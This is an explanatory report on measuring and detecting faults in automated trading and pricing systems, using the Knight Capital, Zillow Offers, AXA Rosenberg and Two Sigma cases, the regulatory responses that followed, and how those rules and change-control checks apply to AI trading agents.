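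The firm also has to decide what would have happened without the tampering. Suppose a portfolio earned $5 million with an altered model, but would have earned $8 million with the approved version, or $12 million if the firm had rejected the model. The loss is $3 million if the firm would have used the approved version, but $7 million if honest tests would have led it to reject the model. Choosing between these figures requires evidence about the firm's approval process, which replaying the trades can't provide.

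Large trades cause another difficulty because past prices include the effect of the trades the firm made and omit the effect of those it would have made instead. This hardly matters for a small portfolio, but a firm that had bought a fifth of a stock's daily volume would have to estimate what the price would have been without those purchases.

An AI agent's own randomness also affects its returns. If an altered agent and its original both vary as much between runs as the agents in Wang's trading tests, the firm would need to replay each about 170 times to estimate the average difference in return with a standard error of half a percentage point. With only one replay of each, the firm could easily attribute a loss to tampering that had no effect, or miss a loss that the tampering caused.

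### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US stocks. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software went wrong as the market opened. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a series of ordinary mistakes.

Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the function that detected when a Power Peg order was complete, but didn't retest the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old code kept sending out small orders because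 it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

In the 45 minutes that the fault lasted, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of stocks that it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of stocks that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight could see the problem without a statistical test because a huge position started building up as soon as the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read such messages when they arrived, and nobody acted on these. While trying to stop the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them run the old code too.

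Knight's loss was also much easier to calculate than AXA Rosenberg's. Without the fault, Knight would have filled the 212 orders and held none of the extra stock, so its loss was what the unwanted positions cost it. The effect on other traders is less certain. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight's orders gave some traders worse prices and others better ones. The SEC didn't estimate those gains and losses, which would require working out what prices would have been that morning without Knight's orders.

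At Knight Capital, comparing the number of shares leaving the router with the number customers had ordered could have stopped the trading almost at once. The same check would not have caught the faulty models at AXA Rosenberg or Two Sigma, because they could place orders of normal size at market prices. A firm that tests its AI agent only for sudden, enormous mistakes, which it would notice anyway, can miss this kind of fault.

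### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes using forecasts of house prices, then renovated and resold them. It closed this business, Zillow Offers, in November 2021. It wrote off about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

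Zillow's public explanation changed within weeks. In October it paused new purchases and cited a shortage of workers and builders. Two weeks later its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company anticipated. The first explanation was partly true, because delays in renovating and reselling homes pushed some sales into the next quarter. Longer delays also expose the owner to more changes in market prices. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032.

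Fortune (2021) reports that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the roughly 18,000 homes it owned or had agreed to buy. Suppose it paid $400,000 for a house and now expects to sell it for $376,000, a loss of 6%. If prices of similar local homes have fallen by 6% since the purchase, Zillow paid a fair price and the whole loss came from the market. If those prices haven't changed, Zillow overpaid by $24,000. If they have fallen by 4%, it overpaid by about $8,300 and lost the rest to the market.

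No exchange publishes prices for individual houses, so an analyst must estimate each of these amounts from sales of other homes. The estimates may also reflect the company's own purchases, if it bought enough neighbouring homes to raise local prices. Re-running the pricing software would show whether it had followed its instructions, but not what the house was worth.

It is also hard to decide which price movements count as bad luck. American house prices overall were still rising in late 2021, though more slowly than before, which suggests that falling prices can't explain most of the loss. But Zillow had to forecast prices several months ahead. If it paid extra for growth that didn't come, the forecast was wrong, though not necessarily careless. Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* quotes Ali Wolf, an economist at another company, Zonda, as saying that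 the pandemic "broke our models". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) concluded that Zillow had struggled to read an overheated market and had overpaid.

A buyer can overpay even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose a company's software values half of all homes 5% too high and the rest 5% too low. If owners accept only the high offers, the company overpays by 5% on every home it buys. A test on all the homes it valued would show no bias, so the company would need a separate test on the homes it bought.

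The size of the loss depends on the measure. The $304 million write-off covers only the fall in the value of the homes. The Inquirer's figure of more than $380 million matches Zillow's loss on homes before tax, interest, depreciation and pay in shares. Before tax but after the other costs, the loss was $422 million. Fortune describes a charge of $540 million in the third quarter, which seems to combine the write-off with losses that Zillow expected in the fourth. None of these figures separates overpayment from movements in the market, and Zillow didn't try to separate them in its announcement.

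Zillow told shareholders in a letter quoted by WRAL TechWire that it had aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". By that standard, a reviewer could fault the decision to hold thousands of homes at once, even without determining whether the software had priced each one correctly.

### What regulators required afterwards

The SEC treated AXA Rosenberg's failure to control its code as a breach of the law in its own right. American investment advisers must have written procedures designed to prevent violations, and the SEC found that the firm's procedures didn't address the risks of developing, testing and changing its model. SEC (2012) describes the resulting actions against the firm and Rosenberg as the first to arise from errors in a quantitative investment model.

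The firm had to hire an independent consultant to review how it documented errors, kept old versions of the code, recorded changes and reported problems that appeared after a change went live. The consultant also had to return for reviews at the end of 2012 and 2013. Staff got a way to report violations anonymously and directly to a committee of senior executives. Such a channel could have helped the employee who found the error, whose superior had told him not to inform the chief investment officer.

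Cadwalader's *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011), a law firm's memo to clients, objected that the SEC's order extended compliance duties to computer code but gave little guidance on how to meet them. It also doubted that compliance staff had the skills to help build complex models. It recommended that firms instead name someone responsible for each major risk and carry out regular audits. This division of work is reasonable if the auditors can understand the model or hire someone who does. They would also need access to the code, and at AXA Rosenberg only a small group led by Rosenberg had full access.

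Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, which was written for automated trading and adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must keep a written description of these controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that they comply. Knight had certified only that it had "processes" to comply. Its account for unmatched trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

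In an earlier accident, in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders. In the settlement, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) and to hire a consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how it linked limits to orders, and how staff should respond when a system fails.

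For Two Sigma, the most useful control would have been a nightly comparison of the live parameters with an approved copy that the modellers couldn't edit. It would have revealed the first change within a day, whatever happened to returns. If researchers did change their models routinely, the comparison would also have flagged many harmless changes, so the firm would have had to require approval before each change. A firm can apply the same check to an AI agent's instructions, model version, tools and saved memory.

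### How the rules apply to AI agents

The American rules described above apply no matter what kind of software makes the decision, though they were not written with language models in mind. The market access rule covers orders that reach an exchange through a broker, including those from customers who direct their own trading. The broker therefore needs the same limits when an AI agent chooses the orders. An investment adviser that lets an agent manage clients' money still needs procedures that suit the risks.

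It is less clear how detailed those procedures must be. Cadwalader noted in 2011 that the AXA Rosenberg order might apply only to quantitative investment models, or to any technology that a firm describes to its clients. A firm that tells clients how its agent controls risk would be wise to assume the broader reading and keep tests that support what it tells them.

The EU has more specific rules for algorithmic trading, which it defines as trading in which a computer decides such things as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that places trades by itself fits that definition. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, investment firms must test such systems before using or substantially updating them, review them every year, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. For every significant change to the software,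 they must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Such a record would help investigators in a case like Two Sigma's if the firm treats a changed parameter as a change to the software.

It is hard to decide what counts as a significant change to an AI agent. The provider may update the model, or the agent may save a new instruction in its memory, without anyone at the investment firm editing code. Either could alter the agent's trades more than an ordinary software update would. A cautious firm would record both and rerun its tests after each.

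These trading rules don't cover the manufacturer's purchasing agent or software that sets prices in a shop. The EU's AI Act requires users of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not ordinary purchasing or retail pricing. Firms that delegate those decisions to AI must mostly choose their own standards for records and review, although general laws on fraud, competition and company accounts still apply.

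### Cases that nobody found

This list includes only faults that someone discovered, and discovery is probably more likely when people lose money. If faults were equally likely to raise or lower returns, and firms found 60% of those that caused losses but only 10% of those that caused gains, about 86% of the known cases would involve losses. The Two Sigma case is unusual because the firm found the changes even though the gains were larger than the losses.

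The times to discovery in these cases may be misleading in the same way, because they leave out faults that are still undiscovered, even after ten years. Firms may also find and fix an error without telling outsiders, as AXA Rosenberg did for months.

A firm can roughly estimate what share of faults its reviewers miss by planting harmless ones in a copy of its system and counting how many they find. If they find 12 of 20, the detection rate for faults of that kind is about 60%, with a 95% interval from roughly 39% to 78%. The planted faults should include some that raise profits, because reviewers who look mainly for losses will tend to miss those.
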